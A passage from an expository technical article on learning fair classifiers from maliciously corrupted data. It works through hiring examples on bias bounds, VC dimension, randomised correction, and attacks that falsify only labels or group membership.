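
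excess gap ≥ min{ α/(2P0), 1 }.

The full proof gives the slightly stronger bound in Theorem 1. When the corruption rate and the minority share are both 1%, the simple formula gives 0.50 and the stronger one gives 0.51.

These false records are also harder to notice than those in the proof of Theorem 1. All applicants from the same college now have the same label, so no contradictory labels reveal the corruption. In the file, both small colleges appear to have students from both groups, which is hardly suspicious.

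This result is also somewhat artificial, because the exact tie in accuracy depends on a restricted hypothesis class. The class excludes the rule that invites colleges 1, 3 and 4, which would make no mistakes in either population and would invite half of the minority.

Near-ties, however, may be common in practice. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) studied the Rashomon set, which is all models whose accuracy on a task is within a chosen tolerance of the best. They found, in theory and in experiments on three datasets, that a model picked at random from this set is much less fair than the fairest model in it. One of their fairness measures was statistical parity, another name for demographic parity. Their set includes every way of assigning decisions to the people in a dataset that is accurate enough to fall within the tolerance, and ordinary training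 might never find some of these models. Even so, their results suggest that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in bias.

Dai and colleagues recommend searching for the fairest of the equally accurate models. They also discuss a legal proposal to require US companies to look for such less discriminatory alternatives before using a model. Searching this way is a sensible way to break a tie on clean data, but it relies on records of group membership, which the adversary in the proof of Theorem 3 has made useless for this purpose. Both college rules have the same measured gap of 0.66 on the corrupted file, so a company that searched carefully could still end up with the rule that excludes the minority.

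### Why accuracy monitoring would miss the bias

Suppose the employer adopts the more biased rule from Theorem 3 and monitors it carefully. Its error rate is exactly the same as the better rule's. The people the employer hires also perform well, because both rules invite only suitable applicants. All the errors are rejections of suitable applicants, whose performance the employer never observes.

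The employer would have to compare the groups' invitation rates among real applicants to discover the bias, which requires knowing who belongs to the minority. Konstantinov and Lampert point out that organisations often do not collect this information when they use a classifier, for privacy reasons, so the bias could go unnoticed for a long time. It could also contaminate later training data if the organisation trains classifiers on its own past decisions.

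*What We Can’t Measure, We Can’t Understand*, a study based on interviews with 38 people working in or near algorithmic fairness, reports that practitioners often lack the demographic data they feel they need to detect bias. The UK government report *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* also finds that many organisations building or using AI systems struggle to obtain this data.

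LinkedIn is a large-scale example. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, report that the company knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members, who volunteered the information in a survey. They considered this sample too small for general fairness measurement, and unrepresentative because members chose whether to answer. When they tried to correct for this self-selection, they could recover the direction of a disparity but had difficulty estimating its size accurately. LinkedIn now combines the survey answers with probabilities estimated from members' surnames and locations, and uses encryption so that only aggregate results are visible.

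If the employer in the hiring example had similar coverage, it would know which group about 600 of its 10,000 applicants belong to. Only about six of those would be from the minority, assuming both groups answered at the same rate. The employer might still notice a rule that never invites anyone from the minority, but six people are too few to reliably detect the milder bias in the example with mixed colleges. There, the fair rule would invite three of the six on average and the biased rule would invite 2.4.

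## Learners that come close to the limit

The impossibility theorem sets a minimum on the bias that an adversary can force, but it does not show whether any learner can stay close to that minimum. Konstantinov and Lampert answered this with two learners whose results they bounded for every malicious adversary. Both learners treat every record in the corrupted file as genuine, measure risk and gap on it, and then choose a classifier from the class.

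### The weighted learner and the filtering learner

The weighted learner needs a number λ, fixed in advance, that sets how much accuracy the employer would give up for a smaller gap. It returns the classifier with the lowest value of

measured risk + λ × measured gap.

With λ = 0.1, for example, the employer would accept one more wrong decision per hundred applicants to shrink the gap by ten percentage points.

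The filtering learner needs no such exchange rate. It finds the lowest measured risk and the lowest measured gap in the class, which may belong to different classifiers. It then keeps every classifier whose measured risk is within 3α of the lowest risk and whose measured gap is within 2Δ of the lowest gap, where Δ is the corruption term from their inequality for a single classifier:

Δ = 2α / (P0/3 + α).

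Both limits also allow for sampling error. The learner returns any classifier that passes both filters, or an arbitrary member of the class if none does.

Setting the filters requires knowing α and P0. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest estimating them, for instance by having a trusted authority check a small random part of the data, or by running a separate survey.

The guarantee for the filtering learner also assumes that a single classifier in the class has both the lowest true risk and the lowest true gap. The college examples satisfy this assumption, but many hiring problems would not. Suppose that 40% of the majority and 20% of the minority are suitable. A perfectly accurate classifier then has a gap of 0.20, while the rule that invites everybody has a gap of zero, so no classifier in a class containing both rules has both the lowest risk and the lowest gap. The assumption is more natural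 for equal opportunity, because a perfectly accurate classifier accepts every suitable applicant in both groups and so has a gap of zero.

| Learner | Guarantee, apart from sampling error | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted | risk + λ × gap is at most 3α + 2λΔ above the lowest value in the class | Theorem 5 |
| Filtering | excess risk is at most 6α and excess gap is at most 4Δ | Theorem 7 |

Theorem 5 holds for every population but bounds only the weighted sum of risk and gap, so a lower risk can offset a larger gap. The larger λ is, the less the risk counts. In the extreme case, a learner that minimises only the measured gap has an excess gap of at most 2Δ.

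### From measured gaps to a guarantee

To prove these guarantees, Konstantinov and Lampert had to bound how far the measured gap could be from the true gap for all classifiers in the class at once. They did so in three steps.

The first step, their Lemma 1, bounds how far the adversary can shift the groups' acceptance rates. By the earlier formula for the shift, each group's rate in the whole file differs from its rate among the untouched records by at most B/(C + B), where C and B are the numbers of genuine and false records in the group. In a large enough file of n records, it is very likely that there are fewer than 1.5αn false records and that each group keeps more than half of the genuine records it would have on average. The shifts in the two groups then add up to at most Δ, however the adversary divides its false records between them.

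The ratio B/(C + B) depends only on the number of records, so the same limit holds for every classifier. A larger class of classifiers therefore does not let the adversary distort the measured gap any further.

The second step bounds the sampling error. Because the marks are random, a group's untouched records are a random sample of its members. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent observations is likely to be from its expected value, therefore applies to any one classifier. The chance of an error larger than t shrinks exponentially as t²P0n grows. This step would fail against a nasty adversary, because that adversary can choose which genuine records survive.

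The third step extends the result from one classifier to the whole class. If a learner compares thousands of classifiers, a few may look fair by luck. For a finite class, multiplying the chance of a large error by the number of classifiers is enough to account for this. An infinite class needs another measure of size, usually the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number d such that the class can produce every possible pattern of decisions on some set of d inputs.

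Rules of the form "invite everyone who scores at least t" have a VC dimension of 1, because a pass mark can accept or reject any single applicant, but no pass mark accepts an applicant with 50 points and rejects one with 70. Rules that set separate pass marks on two tests and require applicants to pass both have a VC dimension of 2. Rules that compare a weighted sum of 20 features with a threshold have a VC dimension of 21.

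A small VC dimension limits the number of patterns that a class can produce on a file. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (en/d)^d patterns on n inputs, where e is about 2.718 and n is at least d. For example, the pass-mark rules can produce only 101 of the roughly 10³⁰ possible patterns on 100 applicants with different scores.

To use this limit, the proof introduces an imaginary second file of the same size. If a classifier's acceptance rate in the first file is far from its true rate, it will probably also be far from its rate in the second file, so it is enough to bound the difference between the two files. The files contain 2n inputs in total, and the number of possible patterns on them grows only as a power of n, while the chance that any one pattern causes a large error shrinks exponentially. Up to logarithmic factors, the remaining sampling error is of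 order √(d/n) for the risk and √(d/(P0·n)) for the gap.

Group imbalance matters for a similar reason in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025), which uses information theory to bound the difference between a classifier's demographic parity gap on its training data and its true gap. For a fixed number of records, the part of the bound that depends on group sizes is smallest when both groups are the same size.

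The guarantees follow from these limits. If every measured gap is within Δ of the true one, measurement can overstate the best classifier's gap by at most Δ and understate another's by at most Δ. A learner that minimises the measured gap can therefore choose a classifier whose true gap is up to 2Δ above the best classifier's. The filtering learner also accepts classifiers whose measured gap is up to 2Δ above the lowest, so the true gap of its choice can be up to 4Δ above the best. For the risk, the same argument with 1.5α in place of Δ gives bounds of 3α and 6α.

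### How much data the learners need

Corruption can shift the measured gap by roughly α/P0, while sampling error shifts it by roughly √(d/(P0·n)). The two are equal when

n = d·P0/α².

Corruption becomes the main source of error once the file is large enough. With a corruption rate of 0.1%, a minority group of 1% and a VC dimension of 1, this happens at about 10,000 records, much as in the earlier comparison for a single classifier.

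In a remark after Theorem 5, Konstantinov and Lampert give the required sample size as order (P0/α)², but their sampling term leads to d·P0/α², where d is the VC dimension. When d is 1, the figure in the remark is the number of minority records needed, not the total. In the example, that figure is 100, and a file needs about 10,000 records to contain that many minority records. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by defining sample size as the minimum number of records needed from each group.

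| Minority share P0 | Minority records at which corruption takes over | Size of the whole file |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |

The table uses a corruption rate of 0.1% and a VC dimension of 1. When the group is rarer, corruption overtakes sampling error at a smaller sample size, because the effect of corruption grows as 1/P0 while sampling error grows only as 1/√P0.

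For the risk, the corresponding sample size is d/α², or a million records, whatever the minority's share. An employer with a 1% minority and between 10,000 and a million records could therefore be misled by collecting more data, because its accuracy estimates would noticeably improve while its estimate of the gap would barely improve.

These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, and the constants in the guarantees are much larger. At a failure probability of 5%, it takes about six million records for the sampling part of the guarantee for the gap to shrink to the size of the corruption part, 2Δ. The theorems require at least 66,000 records at this corruption rate, so they would not cover the employer's 10,000. Konstantinov and Lampert did not try to find the most data-efficient learner.

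For equal opportunity, they prove the same guarantees with P0 replaced by the share of people who are both suitable and in the minority. They also describe a learner that needs less data if the class is finite and contains a perfectly accurate classifier. For a group of fixed size, the number of records this learner needs grows in proportion to 1/α instead of 1/α². A perfect classifier rejects no suitable applicant in the genuine records, so the learner looks for classifiers whose rejection rates among suitable applicants are close to zero. Rates near zero are easier to estimate precisely than rates near one half.

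### How tight the guarantees are

Konstantinov and Lampert describe their lower bounds as "tight up to constant factors", which is mathematically correct. With unlimited data, 2Δ is at most 24 times the excess gap that Theorem 1 shows to be unavoidable, and 4Δ is at most 48 times that gap, whatever the values of α and P0. But the gap only runs from 0 to 1, so a factor of 24 can be the difference between a slight bias and the exclusion of a whole group.

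A limit of 1 or more on the excess gap is uninformative. The filtering learner's limit, 4Δ, is below 1 only if α is less than P0/21. The limit for a learner that minimises the measured gap, 2Δ, is below 1 only if α is less than P0/9. With a minority of 1%, the limits are therefore informative only if there are fewer than 5 false records per 10,000 for the filtering learner, and fewer than about 11 for the other.

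At a corruption rate of 0.1%, or 10 false records per 10,000, 2Δ is 0.92, while the lower bound from Theorem 1 is 0.05. The filtering learner would accept any classifier whose measured gap is within 0.92 of the lowest, which excludes almost no classifiers. An unnecessarily large Δ therefore makes the filtering learner itself worse. The weighted learner does not use Δ, so it may perform much better than its guarantee.

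A more direct calculation uses the bound of Blum and colleagues, which limits the shift in the minority's measured acceptance rate to 0.091 here. This limit, like the one in Lemma 1, is the same for every classifier. Since the adversary does the most damage by using all its false records on the minority, 0.091 is also the largest possible shift in the gap. With unlimited data, a learner that minimises the measured gap therefore has an excess gap of at most twice this amount, or about 0.18.

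The figures of 0.18 and 0.92 describe the same learner facing the same adversary, so they differ only because the proof is loose. Four simplifications in Lemma 1 cause the difference, and the following table adds them one at a time.

| Simplification | Limit on the shift in the gap | Limit on the excess gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Allow for 1.5 times as many false records | 0.13 | 0.26 |
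| Count only half of the genuine records | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Treat the majority as if it were as small as the minority | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Replace 1 − α, which is 0.999, by 1/2 | 0.46 | 0.92 |

The first two simplifications protect against unlucky samples in small datasets and become unnecessary as the dataset grows. The other two only make the algebra easier, and the last one nearly doubles the result.

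If the filtering learner set its filter using the sharper limit of 0.09, its guarantee would improve from a meaningless 1.85 to 0.36, provided that some classifier is best on both counts.

The guarantees for accuracy are loose too. Blanc (2026) notes in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that when the class contains a perfect classifier, a learner that minimises measured risk reaches Kearns and Li's floor of about α/(1 − α), roughly a third of the 3α in Theorem 5. The same limit applies to the excess risk when no perfect classifier exists, because false records can offset at most αn of the chosen classifier's extra mistakes, and these are spread over (1 − α)n genuine records.

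### What remains between the bounds

A learner that minimises the measured gap can reach an excess gap of 0.18. Suppose the class contains two rules. Rule A invites only holders of a certificate that no real applicant has, so it invites nobody and has a gap of zero. Rule B invites certificate holders and also 18% of the majority, so its true gap is 0.18. An adversary adds ten false minority applicants with the certificate to a file with 100 genuine minority applicants. Both rules now appear to invite 10 out of 110 minority applicants, or 9.1%. Rule A's measured gap is 0.091 and Rule B's is about 0.089, so the learner chooses Rule B.

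No better proof could therefore lower the 0.18 for this learner. A different learner might do better, but the lower bound of 0.05 exaggerates how much room there is for improvement. In the proof of Theorem 1, the adversary puts half of its false records in the majority, where they have little effect on the gap. A variation on the college example uses all of them in the minority:

| College | Majority applicants | Minority applicants |
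|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990, all suitable | none |
| 2 | 8,910, all unsuitable | 90, all unsuitable |
| 3 or 4, depending on the population | none | 10, all suitable |

In the college-3 population, the college-3 rule invites 10% of each group and makes no mistakes. The college-4 rule invites 10% of the majority and nobody from the minority, so its gap is 0.10. The adversary adds ten invented, suitable minority applicants from college 4. In the college-4 population, it adds ten from college 3. Either way, the file contains ten suitable minority applicants from each of the two colleges. By the same argument as before, every learner has at least an even chance of an excess gap of 0.10 in one of the two populations. This gap is twice the value from Theorem 1.

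In general, this variation forces an excess gap of η/P0, up to a maximum of 1. When the minority is small, the limit for a learner that minimises the measured gap is 2η/(P0 + η), which is always less than twice the forced gap. The following figures are for a minority of 1% and unlimited data.

| Corruption rate α | Unavoidable excess gap, Theorem 1 | Unavoidable excess gap, variation | Limit when minimising the measured gap | Limit from 2Δ |
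|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.51 | 1 | none below 1 | none below 1 |

The variation reaches an excess gap of 1 in the last row because all the real minority applicants can come from one small college and an equal number of invented ones can come from the other.

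## What randomised classifiers can and cannot repair

Konstantinov and Lampert acknowledge that a learner can avoid their impossibility theorem if its hypothesis class contains a rule that gives everyone the same decision, because such a rule has a demographic parity gap of zero under any attack.

In the four-college example, adding the rule "invite everybody" to the class would lose very little accuracy. The rule's only mistakes are inviting 50 unsuitable minority applicants from college 2 and 50 unsuitable majority applicants from one of the small colleges. Its risk is therefore 0.01, which equals the minority's share. The two are equal for any minority share, because these two sets of applicants make up P0 − η/2 and η/2 of the population, which sum to P0.

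| Rule | Risk in the college-3 population | Gap in the college-3 population |
|---|---|---|
| College-3 rule | 0 | 0.49 |
| College-4 rule | 0.01 | 1 |
| Invite everybody | 0.01 | 0 |

The weighted learner would usually pick the new rule, "invite everybody". On the corrupted file, this rule has a measured risk of 0.015 and gap of 0, while each college rule has a measured risk of 0.010 and gap of 0.66. The new rule therefore has the lowest weighted sum whenever λ is above about 0.0075.

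Using a constant rule to avoid bias causes few errors in the example only because 99% of the applicants are suitable. If 40% were suitable, the better constant rule would be to reject everybody, and it would be wrong about 40% of applicants. An employer needs a compromise between a useful classifier that may be biased and a constant rule, which cannot be biased but is useless for choosing between applicants.

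### Correcting a rate by tossing coins

Randomised classifiers offer such a compromise, even on clean data. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives an example that amounts to eight applicants, four from each of two groups. The four in group A have identical features, and three are suitable. In group D, two applicants have those features, and one is suitable. The other two have different features, and neither is suitable.

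A deterministic classifier must treat the four members of group A alike, so it accepts all of them or none. It can then satisfy demographic parity only by accepting all eight applicants or rejecting all eight, and either way it is wrong about four of them. A randomised classifier can toss a fair coin for each member of group A, accept the first two members of group D and reject the other two. On average, it accepts half of each group and makes three mistakes instead of four.

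This flexibility is more valuable when the data are corrupted. Suppose the employer's class contains the two constant rules and a perfectly accurate classifier that invites half of each group. Ten false minority records raise the minority's measured rate to 60 out of 110, while the majority's stays at 50%. A learner required to equalise the measured rates exactly must now discard the perfect classifier and choose a constant rule, which is wrong half the time. With coin tosses, it could keep the perfect classifier and randomly reject one in twelve of the minority applicants it would invite. This lowers the minority's measured rate to 55 out of 110 and changes only about four decisions per 10,000 real applicants.

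Blum and colleagues build their positive result on this idea. For every classifier h in the original class and any probabilities p and q, they add a classifier that follows h with probability 1 − p. With probability p, it ignores the applicant's features and accepts with probability q. They also let the learner choose h, p and q separately for each group. Hardt and colleagues had earlier used group-specific coin tosses of this kind to correct a finished classifier on clean data.

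The expanded class therefore differs from Konstantinov and Lampert's setting because its classifiers may randomise their decisions and require each applicant's group as an input when making them. An employer that does not collect this information, or is not allowed to use it, cannot apply the method.

### Why the loss of accuracy stays small

Theorem 4 of Blum and colleagues assumes that at least one classifier in the original class has a gap of exactly zero on the clean population. Let h* be the most accurate such classifier. The learner must return a classifier whose acceptance rates in the two groups are equal on the corrupted file. The theorem then bounds how much less accurate that classifier is than h* on the clean population:

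accuracy loss ≤ 2α/(1 − α).

At a corruption rate of 1%, this is about 2%, whatever the minority's share. The theorem does not account for sampling error, so it applies to very large datasets.

The proof corrects h* in each group separately.

1. Let F be the true acceptance rate of h*, which is the same in both groups. In a given group, corruption changes the measured rate from F to G.
2. If G is higher than F, the new classifier overrides h* with probability p = (G − F)/G and rejects the applicant. The measured rate becomes (1 − p)G, which equals F.
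3. If G is lower than F, the new classifier overrides h* with probability p = (F − G)/(1 − G) and accepts the applicant. The measured rate again becomes F.
4. Both groups now have a measured rate of F, so the new classifier has a measured gap of zero.
5. Overriding h* changes a decision only when h* would have decided differently. In a group with share r, the changed decisions therefore make up at most r × |G − F| of the population.
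6. The bound on how far corruption can shift a measured rate gives r × |G − F| ≤ rα/((1 − α)r + α), which is less than α/(1 − α). Adding the two groups gives 2α/(1 − α).

The group's share cancels in the last step. The adversary can greatly shift a small group's measured rate, but correcting that rate affects few people.

Step 5 of the published proof multiplies p by the measured rate G when it should use the clean rate F. The error is harmless because it overstates the number of changed decisions whether G is higher or lower than F.

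The proof builds its classifier from h* and F, which a real learner doesn't know. The learner would instead have to search the expanded class for the lowest measured risk among classifiers with equal measured rates, and false records can skew that search by up to another α/(1 − α). The theorem's bound still covers the total because step 6 counts the adversary's budget twice, although a false record assigned to one group cannot also distort the other group's rate. The corrections together therefore change at most α/(1 − α) of all decisions.

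### A measured gap of zero and a true gap of 0.17

The theorem concerns accuracy on the clean population but parity only on the corrupted data. When one group is rare, a classifier can satisfy parity on the corrupted data and still violate it badly on the clean population.

Suppose again that the corruption rate and the minority's share are both 1%, and that h* invites half of each group. 100 false minority applicants whom h* invites raise the minority's measured invitation rate to 75%. To bring it back to 50%, the correction rejects a third of the minority applicants whom h* would invite. Of the 100 real minority applicants, h* would invite 50, and the correction rejects about 17 of those 50.

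| | Minority's measured rate | Majority's measured rate | Measured gap | Minority's true rate | Majority's true rate | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h* | 75% | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| h* after correction | 50% | 50% | 0 | 33% | 50% | 0.17 |

The correction changes 17 decisions in 10,000, or 0.17%, far below the theorem's limit of 2%. With the slip in step 5, the estimate would be 0.25%. The attack barely reduces accuracy, but it succeeds in violating demographic parity because the learner enforces the fairness constraint. A learner that kept h* despite the measured gap would have treated both groups equally.

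When the adversary uses all its false records in this way, the true gap of the corrected classifier is

ηF(1 − F) / (P0F + η).

If η is much smaller than P0F, this is close to (1 − F) × α/P0, so the true gap still depends on the ratio of corruption to minority share. With F = 50%, the formula gives a gap of about 0.04 for 0.1% corruption and a 1% minority, and almost exactly the same gap for 0.01% corruption and a 0.1% minority.

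A learner that searches the expanded class may do worse than this. Suppose h* makes no mistakes, and the adversary labels its 100 false applicants suitable and gives each of them a certificate that no real applicant has. If the class contains the rule "invite only certificate holders", the learner can apply that rule to the minority and h* to the majority. The certificate rule invites 100 of the 200 minority records, so the measured gap is again zero. It misclassifies the 50 real applicants who are suitable. The corrected h* also misclassifies 50 records, because it rejects a third of the 150 with favourable labels. The two tie on measured gap and error, so the learner may choose either, but the certificate rule invites nobody from the real minority and has a true gap of 0.50. Its accuracy loss is 0.5%, well within the theorem's limit.

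### What randomisation improves

If a classifier's measured gap is zero, its true gap is at most the largest shift the adversary can cause, which is η/(P0 + η) for a small minority. The certificate rule reaches this limit. The limit is twice as large for a deterministic learner that minimises the measured gap, because corruption can also increase the fair classifier's measured gap. Randomisation removes that problem, since the learner can always adjust the fair classifier until its measured gap is zero. With 0.1% corruption and a 1% minority, this lowers the limit from 0.18 to 0.09, but the limit still grows with α/P0.

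Blum and colleagues describe a larger contrast with the earlier work. They say Konstantinov and Lampert showed that proper learners lose a constant amount of accuracy, which does not shrink as the corruption rate falls, while randomised learners lose only an amount of order α. But Theorem 1 of Konstantinov and Lampert gives an excess risk of α/(1 − α) or 2P0P1, whichever is smaller, so the proven loss of accuracy is never more than of order α, although the excess gap can stay constant.

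The wording may come from Konstantinov and Lampert's discussion of "a constant increase in the loss" once α/(1 − α) reaches 2P0P1. The value of 2P0P1 does not depend on α, but for a 1% minority it is only about 0.02. A deterministic learner that requires exactly equal measured rates, like the employer who had to fall back on a constant rule, does risk a constant loss of accuracy. Konstantinov and Lampert's learners avoid this risk because they allow a gap between the measured rates.

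Randomisation cannot remove all of the accuracy loss, even for a learner that ignores fairness. Blanc proved that, when the class contains a perfect classifier, the lowest error a randomised classifier can guarantee against malicious noise is half of Kearns and Li's floor of α/(1 − α), where α is the corruption rate. When α is 1%, this is about 0.5% instead of 1%.

The four-college example shows where the factor of two comes from. A classifier that tosses a fair coin for every applicant from colleges 3 and 4 makes half as many mistakes as the wrong rule in either population, and its excess gap is also half as large, 0.25 instead of 0.51. Randomising therefore leaves the learner with a milder bias for certain, instead of an even chance of a serious one.

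Randomising over classifiers from the class does not always achieve the optimal error. Blanc's learner instead randomises over majority votes, each taken among up to seven of those classifiers, and he proves that on some problems randomising over the classifiers alone cannot match it.

### A lottery for the whole minority

One classifier in the expanded class nearly eliminates the true gap, whatever the adversary does to the minority's records. It applies an ordinary classifier to the majority and admits each minority applicant at random, with probability equal to the majority's measured acceptance rate. That probability does not depend on the minority's records. An adversary who corrupts 1% of the data can still distort the majority's measured rate, but only by about one percentage point, because the majority makes up 99% of the population. The true gap is therefore at most about 0.01.

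The lottery leaves every majority decision unchanged, so its accuracy loss cannot exceed the minority's share of the population. If h* is perfect and half of the minority applicants are suitable, the lottery makes about 50 mistakes per 10,000 applicants, or 0.5%, when the minority is 1% of the population. The error rate rises to about 15% when the minority is 30%. The accuracy loss is therefore smallest for the rarest groups, which are also the most exposed to corruption.

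Few people would call the result fair, because a suitable majority applicant is certain of an invitation while a suitable minority applicant has the same 50% chance as an unsuitable one. Hardt and colleagues criticised demographic parity for permitting this kind of outcome, where an organisation selects qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another at matching rates. They warned that it can arise naturally when there is little training data on a group. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that their own result has a similar limitation, since overall accuracy can remain optimal while the information about the smaller group is "almost entirely washed out".

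A learner that minimises measured risk would not select the lottery. In the certificates example, the lottery misclassifies about 100 of the 200 minority records in the corrupted file, twice as many as the corrected h*. The employer would have to impose the lottery after deciding that the minority's records are too unreliable to use.

Any randomised classifier may also give the same person different decisions on different occasions, as Agarwal and Deshpande note. The employer could avoid this by tossing one coin for each combination of features and keeping the result for everyone who shares it. Blanc shows that fixing the tosses in advance loses little accuracy when no single combination of features is common. It would not work in the four-college example, because everybody from a college would share one toss and the classifier would again be one of a few deterministic rules.

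### Equal opportunity

For proper learners, the unavoidable excess gap under equal opportunity is of order α divided by the share of the population that is both suitable and in the minority. Randomised classifiers lose more accuracy under equal opportunity than under demographic parity. Blum and colleagues prove that the loss can reach order √α, and that it need not be larger if at least some fixed fraction of each group, such as 5%, is suitable. Under demographic parity, every decision that the correction changes helps to move the acceptance rate towards its target. Only suitable applicants count towards the rate under equal opportunity, but the learner cannot restrict its random changes to them, so it may have to change many decisions about unsuitable people as well.

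Their proof of the lower bound uses a minority whose share is √α. With 1% corruption, that is 1,000 of 10,000 applicants. Half of each group is suitable, and a perfect classifier exists. The adversary adds about 100 minority records that have the features of unsuitable applicants but carry the label "suitable". The perfect classifier rejects them, so its measured acceptance rate among suitable minority applicants falls from 100% to 500 out of 600, or 83%. The learner can make the measured rates equal again in two ways:

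- It can accept every minority applicant who has those features. This admits 500 unsuitable people, an error of 5%.
- It can reject a sixth of the suitable majority applicants. This turns away 750 people, an error of 7.5%.

Combining the two gives an error between theirs, so the learner loses at least 5% of its accuracy to 1% corruption. If it accepts all the minority applicants, the harm is lost accuracy and the true equal-opportunity gap is zero, because suitable people in both groups are certain to be invited.

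The adversary does the most damage when the minority's share of the population is √α, where α is the corruption rate. The learner could accept every member of a much smaller group with little loss of accuracy, and the adversary could not move the measured rate of a much larger group far. At low corruption rates, the loss is large relative to the number of false records. With 0.01% corruption and a 1% minority, the same construction lowers accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, fifty times the corruption rate.

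### Equalized odds

Hardt and colleagues also defined a stricter criterion, equalized odds. It requires suitable members of both groups to be accepted at the same rate, and likewise for unsuitable members. Blum and colleagues show that when the minority's share is no larger than the corruption rate, an adversary can ensure that meeting this criterion severely reduces accuracy.

Suppose the minority group makes up 1% of the data, the adversary can corrupt 1% of the records, and half of each group is suitable. The adversary copies every surviving minority record and reverses the label on the copy. The suitable and unsuitable minority records then have the same features, so any classifier, randomised or not, must accept both at the same rate, p.

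To satisfy equalized odds on this file, the classifier must also accept both suitable and unsuitable majority applicants at rate p. It then wrongly rejects a fraction 1 − p of the suitable half and wrongly accepts a fraction p of the unsuitable half, so its error in the majority is (1 − p)/2 + p/2 = 1/2. Randomisation does not help, because the error is the same for every value of p. About 100 false records have made the classifier no more accurate than a coin toss on 9,900 majority applicants, although a perfect classifier may have been available.

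Demographic parity requires only that the two groups have the same acceptance rate, which a learner can adjust without knowing who in the minority is suitable. Equalized odds requires the classifier to distinguish suitable from unsuitable people equally well in both groups. Once the adversary has erased that distinction from the minority's records, the learner can satisfy equalized odds only by ignoring the distinction in the majority too.

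| Criterion | Accuracy loss with randomised classifiers | Loss at 1% corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | order α | at most 2% |
| Equal opportunity | order √α | at least 5% in the example |
| Equalized odds | constant | 50% in the example |

These losses arise because the learner must make the measured rates exactly equal. A learner that knew the corruption rate and the minority's share could tolerate any measured gap that false records could have caused. In the equalized-odds example, it could then keep the perfect classifier, whose measured acceptance rates differ between the groups by about 0.5 among both suitable and unsuitable applicants. But a tolerance of 0.5 would also allow classifiers whose true acceptance rates differ by that much.

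## When only group membership or labels can be falsified

The adversaries in the previous proofs can invent whole applicants, but many real errors affect only one field, as when applicants misstate their ethnicity or a prejudiced manager marks good candidates as unsuitable. Restricting the adversary to falsifying labels weakens it considerably, but restricting it to falsifying group membership does not.

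Suppose again that the employer's classifier invites half of each group and that 100 of the 10,000 applicants belong to the minority. The following table shows how much different adversaries can raise the minority's measured invitation rate.

| What the adversary may change | Records it changes | Minority's measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, in a random 1% of records | 100 | 75% |
| Only the group, in a random 1% of records | about 50 | 67% |
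| Only the group, in records of its choice | 50 | 100% |
| Only the label, in any records | any number | 50% |

In the second row, the adversary records about 50 invited majority applicants as members of the minority. In the third, it records the 50 rejected minority applicants as members of the majority. Choosing which records to alter more than makes up for having no control over features and labels.

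### False labels

False labels cannot change any classifier's measured demographic parity gap, but they can still mislead a learner that optimizes only for accuracy. If half of each group is suitable and the adversary labels the 50 suitable minority applicants as unsuitable, the classifier that best fits the falsified data may reject the whole minority. Its gap would then be 0.50, although only 0.5% of the records are false.

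A learner that also penalizes the measured gap is much safer. False labels change the measured risk of any classifier by at most α, even if the adversary chooses which records to mislabel. With unlimited data, the weighted learner therefore selects a classifier whose risk + λ × gap is at most 2α above the lowest value in the class. If one classifier has both the lowest risk and the lowest gap, the excess gap is at most 2α/λ, whatever the minority's share. With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.1%, this bound is 0.02.

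In the example, though, the learner could invite the 50 unsuitable minority applicants instead of the 50 suitable ones, because either choice gives a gap of zero and 50 apparent mistakes on the falsified file. Under equal opportunity, even the measured gap is unreliable, because the labels determine which applicants are counted.

### False group membership

The college example in which every applicant from colleges 3 and 4 is suitable shows why false group entries do more harm. Its two populations have the same features and labels, and differ only in which small college's 50 applicants belong to the minority. An adversary who can choose which records to corrupt changes the recorded group of a random half of the applicants from each small college. In both populations, each small college then has about 25 applicants recorded as minority and 25 as majority, so no learner can tell the populations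 apart.

This takes about 50 changes, or 0.5% of the records, which is half the rate the malicious adversary needed to force the same excess gap of 0.51. In general, an adversary who can falsify only group membership or labels can force an excess gap of α/(P0P1), up to 1, so the damage still depends on the ratio of the corruption rate to the group's share.

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, designed a learner for an adversary who sees the whole clean file, chooses any fraction α of the records and changes only their group entries. They measure fairness as the lowest group's acceptance rate divided by the highest group's, so a ratio of 1 means all groups are accepted at the same rate. A poor ratio does not always mean a large gap between the rates. Acceptance rates of 10% and 40% give a ratio of 0.25 and a gap of 0.30, while rates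 of 1% and 2% give a ratio of 0.5 but a gap of only 0.01.

The employer chooses a minimum ratio τ, such as 0.8. Let f* be the most accurate classifier in the class that meets this minimum on the clean population. Celis and colleagues assume that the learner knows a number m > 0 such that, for every group a,

P(f* accepts the person and A = a) ≥ m.

m is a share of the whole population, not of the group. If the minority makes up 20% of the population and f* accepts half of it, m can be 0.1. For the employer's minority of 1%, m can be at most 0.005. For other fairness criteria, acceptance is replaced by the event that the criterion counts, such as being both suitable and accepted.

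### The stability constraint

The learner minimises measured risk among classifiers that pass two tests on the corrupted file. Leaving out the allowance for sampling error, the tests are:

measured ratio ≥ τ × ((1 − α/m) / (1 + α/m))²

share of the file in group a and accepted ≥ m − α, for every group a.

The first test relaxes the employer's minimum so that f* still passes if the adversary makes it look less fair. The second test keeps the measured ratio informative. If a classifier accepts only ten minority applicants, an adversary can reduce the minority's measured acceptance rate to zero by changing ten group entries. For any classifier that passes the second test, the accepted real members of each group make up at least m − 2α of the population, so changing a fraction α of the records can distort the ratio only by a limited factor.

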